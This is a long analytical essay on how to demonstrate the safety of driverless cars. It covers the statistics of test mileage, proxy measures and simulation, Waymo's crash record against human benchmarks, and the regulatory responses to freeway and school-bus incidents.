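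### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that failures are independent, so they don't hold when failures share a common cause. If faults always killed five people at a time, the same death rate would mean a fifth as many fatal events, and the company would need to drive 1.37 billion miles without a death instead of 275 million. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to such cases by adding a second unknown, the chance that a system fails again right after a failure.

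The software also has to stay the same. If a fleet of 10,000 cars gets a new version every month, each version drives about 180 million miles at Kalra and Paddock's speed, too few even for the easiest test. Most updates probably make the cars safer, but Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do. Companies therefore need a reason to count miles driven by older versions, such as a backup system that has not changed.

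Some researchers have looked instead at how often a human had to take over from the computer. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied models of software improvement to 51 months of such data from Waymo. In later work, they warn against basing safety decisions on the trend in takeovers, although it is useful for planning. A company can reduce takeovers by telling its test drivers to wait longer before they intervene.

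Finally, test miles have to resemble the miles the cars will drive in service. If half of a city's road deaths occur at night and the company tests only by day, its clean record doesn't show how safe the cars are at night. Test cars also usually carry a trained driver who can prevent a crash, so the company has to work out what the car would have done alone.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides whether to let a car continue or to intervene. The software can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. They found that if the log doesn't record which kind of failure occurred, even an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously can end up dangerously optimistic about the software's safety.

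Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observed that expensive analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents are often wrong, and did not attribute this to bad intent. Such errors limit the confidence that any statistical test can justify. If one analysis in 100 rests on a false assumption, a result reported with 99.9% confidence deserves no more than about 99%.

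### Counting something more common

Since deaths are so rare, a company could count crashes instead. In a mailing-list post, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, the safety engineer Bishop (2016) argued that crashes might be the better measure, because driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that stop a crash from becoming fatal. He estimated that 100 cars could collect enough miles in a year. Thomas (2016) replied that the cars must also face the same range of conditions as human drivers, and equally often.

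The method also assumes that a robotaxi crash is as likely to be fatal as a crash involving a human driver. In Kalra and Paddock's figures, there is one death for every 174 reported crashes. If robotaxis have half as many crashes but each is three times as likely to be fatal, deaths rise by 50%. This could happen if the cars avoid most bumps in car parks but sometimes, when travelling at high speed, fail to see a stopped lorry. Injuries, especially serious ones, are a better substitute for deaths than crashes are because they are a closer guide to the death rate, but the data take longer to collect.

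ISO 21448 allows a more formal version of this idea. In the earlier example of automatic emergency braking, the feature may brake without cause once in 2 million km, so a test would need about 6 million km without a false alarm. But a false alarm is harmless if no car is close behind. If only one in 40 causes a collision, the feature may brake without cause once every 50,000 km, and about 150,000 km without a false alarm is enough. Betschinske and colleagues consider this method well developed, but the company has to know the share of false alarms that cause a collision. That share can change with the system, for example if the car brakes harder and gives the driver behind less time to react.

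Near misses are even more common. Statisticians can measure how close cars come to colliding, fit a curve to the closest encounters and extend it to estimate the number of collisions. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 encounters within one second of a collision, including 100 within half a second. If the number keeps falling tenfold with each half second, we should expect about ten collisions. This method works only if collisions happen in the same way as near misses. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian at all may hit someone without having any near misses of that kind first.

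### Making danger frequent

In a simulator, engineers can make dangerous events happen as often as they like. Suppose a child runs into the road once in 100,000 km of real traffic. Engineers simulate this every 100 km, which is 1,000 times as often, and count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. If the car hits the child 50 times in a million simulated kilometres, the estimate for real traffic is 0.05 collisions per million km. This technique, called importance sampling, can greatly reduce the amount of driving needed. Software can also learn to look for situations in which a car fails, and *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense reinforcement learning as an example. To estimate how often those failures will happen, engineers still have to know how common each situation is on real roads.

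Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that concentrating on dangerous situations isn't always the best way to find faults either. Suppose engineers divide traffic into 100 kinds of situation and test each kind 100 times. If a fault appears only in a kind that makes up 0.1% of traffic, 10,000 randomly chosen tests would include only about ten of that kind, so the planned tests are much better at finding the fault. If the kind makes up 20% of traffic, the random tests would include about 2,000 of it, and the planned tests would be more likely to miss the fault, which is more dangerous than the rare one.

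The simulator also has to be realistic. Zhao and colleagues propose comparing it with a sample of real driving. In their invented example, cars have near misses in 17 of 500 real situations, or 3.4%, and in 45 of 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. The simulator fails because the test requires 95% confidence that the two rates differ by no more than two percentage points. After engineers improve the simulator, its rate rises to 2.9% and it passes.

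This works for near misses, but not for deaths. Both a real sample of 500 situations and a far too optimistic simulation will almost certainly contain no deaths, so the two will match. Zhao and colleagues recognise this problem, and want to combine such comparisons with evidence about the physics in the simulator and how carefully its makers built it. That may give good reason to trust simulated braking distances, but the same trust is harder to justify for simulated pedestrians, whose behaviour nobody can calculate from physics.

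Engineers can also reconstruct real fatal crashes and replace one of the drivers with the automated system. This avoids inventing dangerous situations and directly tests whether the system would have prevented those deaths. But the engineers have to guess how the other people would have reacted to a car that behaved differently. Salako and Muhammad likewise say that simulating what would have happened if a car had not braked can give a plausible answer but not necessarily a definitive one.

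Reconstructions also leave out crashes that only a computer would cause, no matter how many old crashes they include. Suppose that the system would have prevented 80 of 100 deaths in the reconstructed crashes but would cause 30 new deaths over the same distance. It would then reduce deaths by 50%, not 80%.

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of reducing test driving, including most of these. They found that all had substantial gaps or weaknesses and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. Combining methods helps most when their weaknesses differ. For example, crash counts include the new kinds of crash that reconstructions miss, and reconstructions show how the car handles situations severe enough to kill.

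Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies, along with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. Salako and Muhammad describe a related scheme called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company starts with limited use and expands as safe operation justifies more confidence. Without any prior evidence, expansion would be slow. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a company that wants a 90% chance of no deaths in the next stage can drive only a ninth as many miles in that stage as it has driven so far, so 90 million miles without a death would justify another 10 million. Strong evidence from design and simulation would allow longer stages, but people who share the road with the first cars would still be exposed to the risk when the evidence is weakest.

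## What does the record of driverless cars show?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles in five American urban areas with nobody at the wheel. That is almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's simplest test requires, but those miles must be driven without a death. On its safety website, Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

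| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The counts are approximate because they are calculated from percentages and differences that Waymo rounded. They include every crash in these categories, whoever was at fault. Waymo's cars also had 93% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian and 86% fewer that injured a cyclist.

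### How Waymo makes the comparison

American companies must report crashes of their automated cars to NHTSA under a rule called the Standing General Order. For years the rule covered even tiny scrapes, which human drivers rarely report. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag.

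The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison. It also counts vehicles involved in crashes rather than crashes. In 2022 Americans had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, so counting crashes would understate the human rate by more than 40%.

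Waymo then makes two adjustments. The first accounts for injury crashes that the police never hear about, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of the total. Waymo therefore divides the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises the benchmark by 47%. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't apply the correction to its benchmarks for serious-injury crashes and airbag deployments.

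The other adjustment is for location. Crashes are more common in dense city centres, so Waymo gives more weight to the parts of a county where its cars drive most. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, cites a study of San Francisco. The study found that human drivers would have had a crash rate over 30% above the county average if they had driven where the robotaxis did after their commercial launch.

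### Three serious crashes

The 95% reduction depends on only three crashes, so luck could have changed it noticeably. If Waymo's cars had 8.8 serious crashes over this distance on average, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be 2.5%. If they had 0.6 on average, the chance of seeing three or more would also be 2.5%. Statisticians call the range from 0.6 to 8.8 the exact Poisson interval, at a 95% confidence level. Dividing both ends by the 58 expected crashes gives

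0.6 ÷ 58 ≈ 1% and 8.8 ÷ 58 ≈ 15%

so the true reduction lies roughly between 85% and 99%. Even 85% is far more than a positive risk balance requires.

The interval accounts for chance but not for errors in the human benchmark. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the expected serious crashes but less than a third of the miles, so an error in its benchmark would affect the whole result. Excluding San Francisco, human drivers would have had about 25 serious crashes and Waymo had one, a reduction of 96%, or at least 78% after allowing for chance.

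The reported reduction in serious crashes rose from 92% over 170 million miles in March (Waymo, 2026) to 94% over 220 million miles in July (Quartz). Both figures correspond to about three crashes, so the reduction grew because the cars drove more miles while the number of crashes stayed about the same.

Part of the reason may be a delay in counting. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report puts someone's injuries in one of the two most severe categories. If it can't get the report in time, it marks the crash as "unknown". In June 2026 a speeding SUV hit a Waymo that was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona. Waymo told NHTSA that the SUV's driver had serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The total apparently did not rise, so either the police considered the injuries less serious or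 their report was still missing. Adding five such cases would bring the total to eight serious crashes and the reduction to 86%, with a range from 73% to 94%.

A single crash can also count twice, because Waymo counts vehicles rather than crashes. In November 2026, two Waymos were involved in a crash in Phoenix that left one person with life-threatening injuries (Wong, 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*). This crash could add two to the total, and such cases will become more common as the fleet grows.

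### Deaths

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for fatal crashes because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 US road death rate, about three people would have died over 271.3 million miles. But that rate includes freeways and country roads, and it counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes.

Data from researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, allow a better estimate. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways, in the urban areas where Waymo operated from 2021 to 2024. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance.

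Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash of a driverless car in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. At least two fatal crashes involving Waymos followed in 2025. *Waymo (AV) accident statistics*, a page by the law firm Hastings and Hastings, describes one in San Francisco that January, in which a Tesla reportedly travelling at about 98 miles per hour hit several vehicles at a red light, including an empty Waymo. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.

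The other death happened in Tempe, Arizona, in September. An empty Waymo was slowing to turn right when a motorcyclist ran into it from behind and fell into the next lane. A passing car then hit the motorcyclist, and its driver fled. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces this account from Waymo's report to NHTSA.

Waymo's comparison counts deaths among the serious crashes, so it can include at most one more fatal crash by June 2026. Its rates by city imply two serious crashes in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe. The third may be a November 2023 crash in San Francisco, described in The Machine Record's *A car fleeing a California Highway Patrol pursuit ran a red light*. A driver fleeing the highway patrol ran a red light, hit a Waymo and another car, and then struck two pedestrians. There could still be fatal crashes on freeways, or some for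 which Waymo has no police report.

If Waymo's cars were in only two fatal crashes, that is 67% fewer than the six expected of human drivers. But the uncertainty range runs from 96% fewer to 20% more, so the figures do not prove that Waymo's cars are less likely to be in a fatal crash. Leaving out both crashes because another vehicle ran into the Waymo each time would be unfair to human drivers, whose expected crashes also include many in which somebody else hit them.

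Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results make it more plausible that the cars will prevent deaths, though the simulations leave out any new crashes the software would cause.

### What other studies found

Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of the comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into 11 types. In Waymo's newer data, which uses the same breakdown, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, and Waymo had 15, a reduction of 96%. For rear-end collisions, the reduction was only 48%, from 169 to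 88.

These rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and usually another driver runs into the Waymo. In 17 of the 25 most severe crashes examined in Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions*, another car had hit a Waymo from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance. Because the computer never looks away, it can avoid hitting the car in front, but it has much less control over whether the driver behind hits it.

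Waymo has also worked with the insurer Swiss Re, which has records of claims for damage and injury. Their first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer claims for property damage and no claims for bodily injury. The second covered 25.3 million miles:

| Compared with | Fewer property damage claims | Fewer bodily injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human-driven cars | 88% | 92% |
| Cars from model years 2018 to 2021 | 86% | 90% |

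The second row removes most of the advantage robotaxis get from being new. The figures imply that newer cars driven by people had about 20% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general, which explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage. But the claims data show how often people held Waymo liable, so they are a poor guide to how often its cars are in crashes that other drivers cause.

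The IIHS study is the most useful check on Waymo's figures because people outside the company did it with a different method. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal crash records from all companies. They removed duplicates, crashes on private land and cases where a person was driving. For the 736 that remained, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved driverless Waymos.

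Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers (range 60% to 75%) and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers".

Waymo's estimated safety advantage in San Francisco depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo's comparison gives 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while the IIHS figures give 76%. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles there, more than five times the IIHS figure of 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from location, because the IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo's is weighted towards the streets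 its cars use most. Waymo's choice is more sensible, but it also produces a more favourable result for the company.

Comparing all of Waymo's reported injury crashes with the lower IIHS benchmarks shows how much the result depends on such choices. By those benchmarks, human drivers would have had about 373 injury crashes over Waymo's distance in the four areas that IIHS covered, while Waymo had about 176, still 53% fewer. The test is too harsh on Waymo, because it includes every injury that anyone reported in a Waymo crash but only those human crashes that reached police records.

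### The main objections

Robotaxis often drive to their next passenger with nobody inside, so fewer people can get hurt in a crash. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymos that crashed were empty. Six of those 31 crashes involved an injury or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 with people on board. If crashes with empty cars had caused injuries as often as those with occupied cars, the reduction in injury crashes would have been about 74% instead of 81%.

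Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments also fell by 82%. The reduction in injuries to pedestrians doesn't depend on passengers either. Empty trips could also add traffic, but the risk of an injury crash is about 18% as high per Waymo mile as per human-driven mile. The company's cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before such crashes increased. This calculation doesn't apply to passengers who would otherwise have taken the bus or walked.

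A stronger objection is that Waymo pools data from all its software versions. The company points out that recent miles dominate the total and that splitting the data would make the results less certain. Both points are true, but pooling can hide a bad update. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles from April to June 2026, or about 17 million a month. If one month's software had been no safer than human drivers, it would have caused about four extra serious crashes, and the overall reduction would still have been 88%. So the pooled record, though good evidence about Waymo's past as a whole, is much weaker evidence about next month's software.

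Critics also complain that most of the evidence comes from Waymo. The company chose the method and added the weighting by location in January 2025, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). It publishes the data others need to repeat the calculation, and the law requires it to report crashes, but such reports may still be incomplete. Teoh and colleagues cite a settlement between NHTSA and Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, over Cruise's failure to report fully on a crash involving a pedestrian.

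The IIHS study only partly answers this objection, since it relied on Waymo's mileage figures and on companies' own descriptions of crashes. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo's researchers on guidelines for such comparisons. But modest errors could not produce a result this large. To hide a serious crash rate as high as that of human drivers, Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage about twentyfold or leave out around 55 serious crashes.

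Waymo's cities have little snow, so the comparison is fair for mild weather but doesn't show how safe its cars would be in a Minneapolis winter. The human mileage data also don't include the time of day. Human drivers crash more often late at night, and 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes. If robotaxis do more of their driving at night than other cars do, the comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo.

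The comparison's exclusion of freeways is a bigger gap. In February 2026 a Waymo collided with other vehicles on a freeway and then hit a sign on a stopped lorry while trying to leave the road, according to another federal report reproduced by Platform Aeronaut. Without crashes like this, the comparison can't show whether the cars are safe on the roads from which California later barred them.

Finally, the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. If sober, attentive people have half as many serious crashes as the average driver, they would have had 29 over the distance Waymo drove. Waymo had three, which is 90% fewer, or at least 70% fewer after allowing for chance. For serious injuries on ordinary city streets, Waymo therefore probably meets Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver.

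### Other companies

These analyses can't be repeated for Waymo's competitors, because companies have to report their crashes but not the miles they drive. IIHS found that only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Scanlon and colleagues also wrote that only one company had released enough data for a rigorous analysis.

Tesla is the competitor most people would like to compare with Waymo. Most Teslas that steer themselves use a system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which requires an attentive driver. The driver prevents some crashes that the software would have had alone, so a low crash rate for supervised Teslas would not show that they could drive safely without one. Tesla launched its robotaxi service only in June 2025, after the period that IIHS studied. A fair comparison would need the number of miles Tesla's cars have driven on city streets without human supervision,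 and the number of crashes over those miles.

Crash counts alone aren't enough to compare companies' safety, because a crash rate also depends on the miles driven. Teoh and colleagues found 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars that people would or might have reported to the police, compared with 64 for Waymo, but they lacked the detailed mileage to calculate Cruise's rate. Cruise had 32 of its crashes in San Francisco, where human drivers had 2.4 per million miles, so it would have had to drive more than 13 million miles there to have a lower rate than humans. Mileage was also a problem for Zoox, another robotaxi company, which had 10 such crashes, most of them with a person supervising.

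Waymo's record is also not a fair sample of the industry. Uber ended its programme after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, with a safety driver behind the wheel. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Waymo, which has the longest record, avoided such a disaster, so its crash rate is probably better than a newcomer's would be. Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its mileage by month and location, and to separate driverless miles from supervised ones. With those figures, regulators could judge each company on its own record.

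## Can a system that reduces total harm still be unacceptable?

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for automated cars, barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. On 5 November three of the company's cars had driven into a stretch of US Route 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

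The DMV called Waymo's freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions.

The order could be justified even if Waymo's crash statistics are correct. The company's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so its 95% reduction in serious crashes doesn't cover the roads in question. Including freeways would still have missed these incidents, because the comparison counts only crashes. A car that drives through a closed work zone without hitting anyone adds miles but no crash, which slightly improves the company's crash rate.

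This was also Waymo's second attempt to solve the problem. It had stopped freeway trips in May after similar incidents, and in June it recalled thousands of robotaxis to update their software. NHTSA had counted 13 cases in Phoenix and San Francisco in April and May, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). Freeway trips resumed in late July, and by early November the cars were driving into construction zones again.

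At that rate there would be 78 such cases a year. If one in 500 killed a road worker, a worker would die about every six years. A large fleet could easily save more lives than that among passengers and other drivers, so it could reduce total deaths while still driving into work zones. The DMV's stated reasons include no such calculation. It considered the repeated danger to the workers sufficient reason to act.

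The order will stay in force until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The published conditions include no numerical standard. By the rule of three, a company that wanted to show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 closures would need them to encounter 3,000 closures without entering any.

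### The school buses

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after media reports that a Waymo had failed to do so (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo filed a recall that December. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars sometimes stopped or began to stop for a bus, then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out.

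By then every affected car had new software. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed this was enough and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend its service in school districts. But the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates accidents, is looking into further incidents in Austin. It lists two from January 2026, one involving a bus on a special-needs route.

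On 6 November 2026, the day of the incident with the highway patrol, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymos. A recall query reviews whether a recall has fixed the defect. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished updating its cars. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March, and notes that the total number of incidents is not public.

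Without that total, it is hard to judge how well the update worked. Waymo's cars drove far more miles the following year, and by then people were watching for such incidents. So the update may have made each encounter with a bus safer, but it clearly didn't solve the problem.

### Why a lower total is not enough

In 2024, Koopman and Widen used school buses to make the more general argument that a system can reduce total harm and still be unacceptable. If automated cars halved the number of road deaths, but everyone they killed was a child at a school bus, hardly anyone would accept them despite their excellent risk balance.

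Koopman and Widen conclude that a positive risk balance is necessary but not sufficient. A company must also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, avoid negligent driving, prevent patterns of avoidable loss, guard against common-cause failures and follow the industry's safety standards. The cars in their example would probably fail the first three of these additional conditions, though a car can fail just one.

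Risk transfer is the easiest to show with numbers. In an invented country, automated cars replace all human drivers:

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 70 | 25 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 15 |
| Cyclists | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 55 |

Suppose autonomous cars reduce total harm by 45% but make cyclists 50% more likely to die. Cyclists would have good reason to complain, especially if the cars could protect them by passing more slowly and leaving more room.

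A European Commission expert group recommended in 2020 that no category of road user be at greater risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving. The cars in the table would fail this test. It is much stricter than a positive risk balance, which depends only on the bottom row.

It is difficult to decide which groups to check for added risk. If a regulator checks 20 groups, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will wrongly appear to be worse off (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the regulator uses only a few broad groups, children at school buses are counted with all other pedestrians, and extra harm to them could go unnoticed. Waymo's record on city streets shows large reductions in injuries to both pedestrians and cyclists, so there is no sign that its cars shift risk onto either group as a whole. The record has no separate figures for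 road workers or for children getting off a bus. Crash statistics are not much help for such small groups, so companies have to test directly how their cars behave around them.

### Bad driving with a good average

The law judges human drivers one act at a time. Someone who runs a red light and hits a pedestrian cannot defend himself by pointing to 20 years without an accident. Koopman and Widen want the same principle to apply when a computer drives.

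California has started to act on individual traffic violations by automated cars, regardless of how the fleet performs on average. Since July 2026, police officers there have been able to issue a notice when they see an automated car break a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

A pattern of avoidable deaths can be unacceptable even if each death might be excusable by itself. Suppose one fleet kills 50 people a year in 50 unrelated ways, while another kills 50 by making the same mistake each time. The second company could prevent all 50 deaths by correcting one fault. If it knows about the fault and keeps the fleet on the road, the deaths are much harder to excuse. Recalls of ordinary cars follow the same logic, since a manufacturer has to repair defective brakes even if its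 cars have the best safety record in the country.

The failures in construction zones and around school buses were both patterns of this kind, but here regulators acted on the dangerous behaviour without waiting for deaths. That is sensible when the behaviour is so closely connected to the harm. One Waymo passing a school bus could be an oddity, but a series that continues after a software fix suggests that the company either hasn't found the cause or hasn't tested the fix well enough.

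### One mistake, many cars

If human drivers wrongly enter one closure in 1,000, and each decides independently, the chance that three given drivers all enter the same closure is one in a billion. Three copies of the same software approaching the same cones are likely to make the same decision. Shared software is a much more plausible explanation of what happened on Route 101 than three independent errors.

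Software updates can make such failures far worse. Suppose a company with 3,000 cars installs an update with a fault that makes each car crash, on average, once every 1,000 hours of driving. If every car gets the update at once and drives all day, there will be about 72 crashes in the first 24 hours. If the company starts with 30 cars, it should expect fewer than one crash in that time, and it can stop the update before the other cars receive it. But a staged release doesn't help with a fault that appears only in unusual conditions, such as the first snowfall of the winter, if the whole fleet has the update by then.

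Seventy-two crashes in one day could overwhelm a city's hospitals, so regulators need powers over whole fleets. Under rules California adopted in April 2026, local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that the department can restrict the size of a fleet and how fast, where and in what weather its cars drive. Limiting fleet size makes more sense if a single fault could affect every car on the same day than if only the risk per mile matters.

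Koopman and Widen's remaining condition, conformity to safety standards, is meant to catch problems before anyone has driven enough miles to measure them. If a company follows ISO 21448, for example, its engineers have looked systematically for dangerous situations. That is useful evidence, but weaker than a good safety record, because a team can follow the procedure carefully and still overlook a hazard such as a road worker in yellow.

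California lets companies choose their own safety standards for automated driving systems, but they must explain which standards and methods they used and submit a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that "no single overarching safety standard exists" for these systems.

The safety case has to provide most of the evidence of safety, because the state's mileage requirement is low. A company needs 100,000 test miles before it can offer driverless rides in ordinary cars. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would average 0.19 reported crashes over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as they are would have an 83% chance of completing it without one.

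### The people who die while regulators wait

Each additional condition for approval gives regulators another reason to refuse a car that would save lives. If a city turns away robotaxis because they are bad at detecting wheelchairs, someone will die in a drunk-driving crash that a robotaxi would have prevented. Nobody will know who that person was, and no family will sue the city. Officials get blamed for deaths caused by cars they approved but get almost no blame for deaths caused by delay, so they have an incentive to be too cautious.

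Each added condition also makes it more likely that a safe car will be rejected. Suppose a safe car has a 95% chance of passing each test a regulator sets. If the results are independent, it has a 26% chance of failing at least one of six tests, and a 46% chance of failing at least one of twelve. A list of tests that each seem lenient can therefore keep safe cars off the road for a long time. Such delays are a reason for concern because Kalra and Groves estimated, using a model, that waiting for nearly perfect cars could lead to up to half a million additional deaths.

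How many more people die because of a delay depends on the size of the fleet. If Waymo drove 20 million freeway miles a year in California, human drivers covering the same distance at the 2013 national rate would kill someone about every five years. A three-month ban would lead to around 0.05 additional deaths, even if the robotaxis never killed anybody. The company can also keep learning during the ban because it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, as Sataua reported.

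Grounding a mature national fleet that saves 14,000 lives a year would lead to nearly 1,200 more deaths in a month. Regulators should therefore insist on fixes while fleets are small. Once fleets are large, a ban would lead to far more deaths, although a fault shared by every car would also do far more damage.

Regulators can usually restrict a dangerous fleet instead of accepting it as it is or banning it. Take Koopman and Widen's example, and suppose that human drivers kill 100 people a year and automated cars would kill 50, all of them children at school buses. Banning the cars would double the number of deaths. But the city could order them to stay parked while school buses are running. If a tenth of all driving happens during those hours and people take over the trips, they would kill about ten people a year, and the automated cars would kill nobody the rest of the time. The restriction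 would save 40 more lives a year than leaving the cars unrestricted and 90 more than banning them.

California's order resembles this compromise, since Waymo can still carry passengers on surface streets. Some trips will take longer, and some passengers may go back to driving themselves on the freeway, but this is a much smaller loss than a ban on the whole service would be.

The case is difficult when no restriction or repair works. Suppose that in the invented country with 55 deaths, the company has tried everything and cyclists are still worse off. Each year, refusing the cars would protect five cyclists but lead to the deaths of 50 other people. An absolute rule against risk transfer seems hard to defend there. The government could approve the cars and spend some of what society gains on separate cycle lanes. It would be better to require companies to meet Koopman and Widen's conditions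 whenever they can, and to place a heavy burden of proof on any company that says it can't.

### Who decides what is unreasonable?

A lower crash rate doesn't by itself establish that Waymo's cars are safe enough, and Waymo doesn't claim that it does. The company decides whether to release new software by using the twelve acceptance criteria that Favarò and colleagues describe.

Favarò and colleagues treat each approval as a risk assessment. Reviewers compare the residual risk of a new version with the criteria, and the company then decides whether the version shows an absence of unreasonable risk. The criteria cover different kinds of danger. A predicted collision rate can show that total harm will probably fall, but it doesn't measure the risk that a hacker could seize control of a fleet with a perfect record, so cybersecurity needs its own criterion. Favarò and colleagues warn that copying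 the list is not enough for other companies, because they also need good safety management.

Koopman objects to the underlying definition because it refers to what society would accept, while in practice a company that wants to sell rides makes that judgement. The definition also encourages engineers to express everything as a quantity of risk. If the chance of hitting a child is tiny, illegally passing a stopped school bus can look like a small addition to the total risk, even though most parents would be furious.

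He and Widen would instead call a system safe when it satisfies all its safety constraints. A constraint can be a limit on risk or a requirement such as stopping for school buses. A company can't offset a violation by doing better elsewhere.

This is an improvement, but it still requires a numerical limit on how often cars may fail. No car will recognise every school bus in all weather, so a constraint that it must never pass a stopped one would be another demand for zero failures. One option is to require cars to pass stopped buses less often than careful drivers do, which regulators could check with the cameras that many buses carry.

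Waymo's list contains several separate requirements, so in practice it may not differ much from a set of constraints. The more important difference is that outsiders can't see the numerical targets. The software that returned to the freeways in July had presumably passed Waymo's review, but less than four months later the DMV called the cars an imminent hazard. Either Waymo's targets were too lenient or its predictions were wrong, and nobody outside the company can tell which without seeing the targets.

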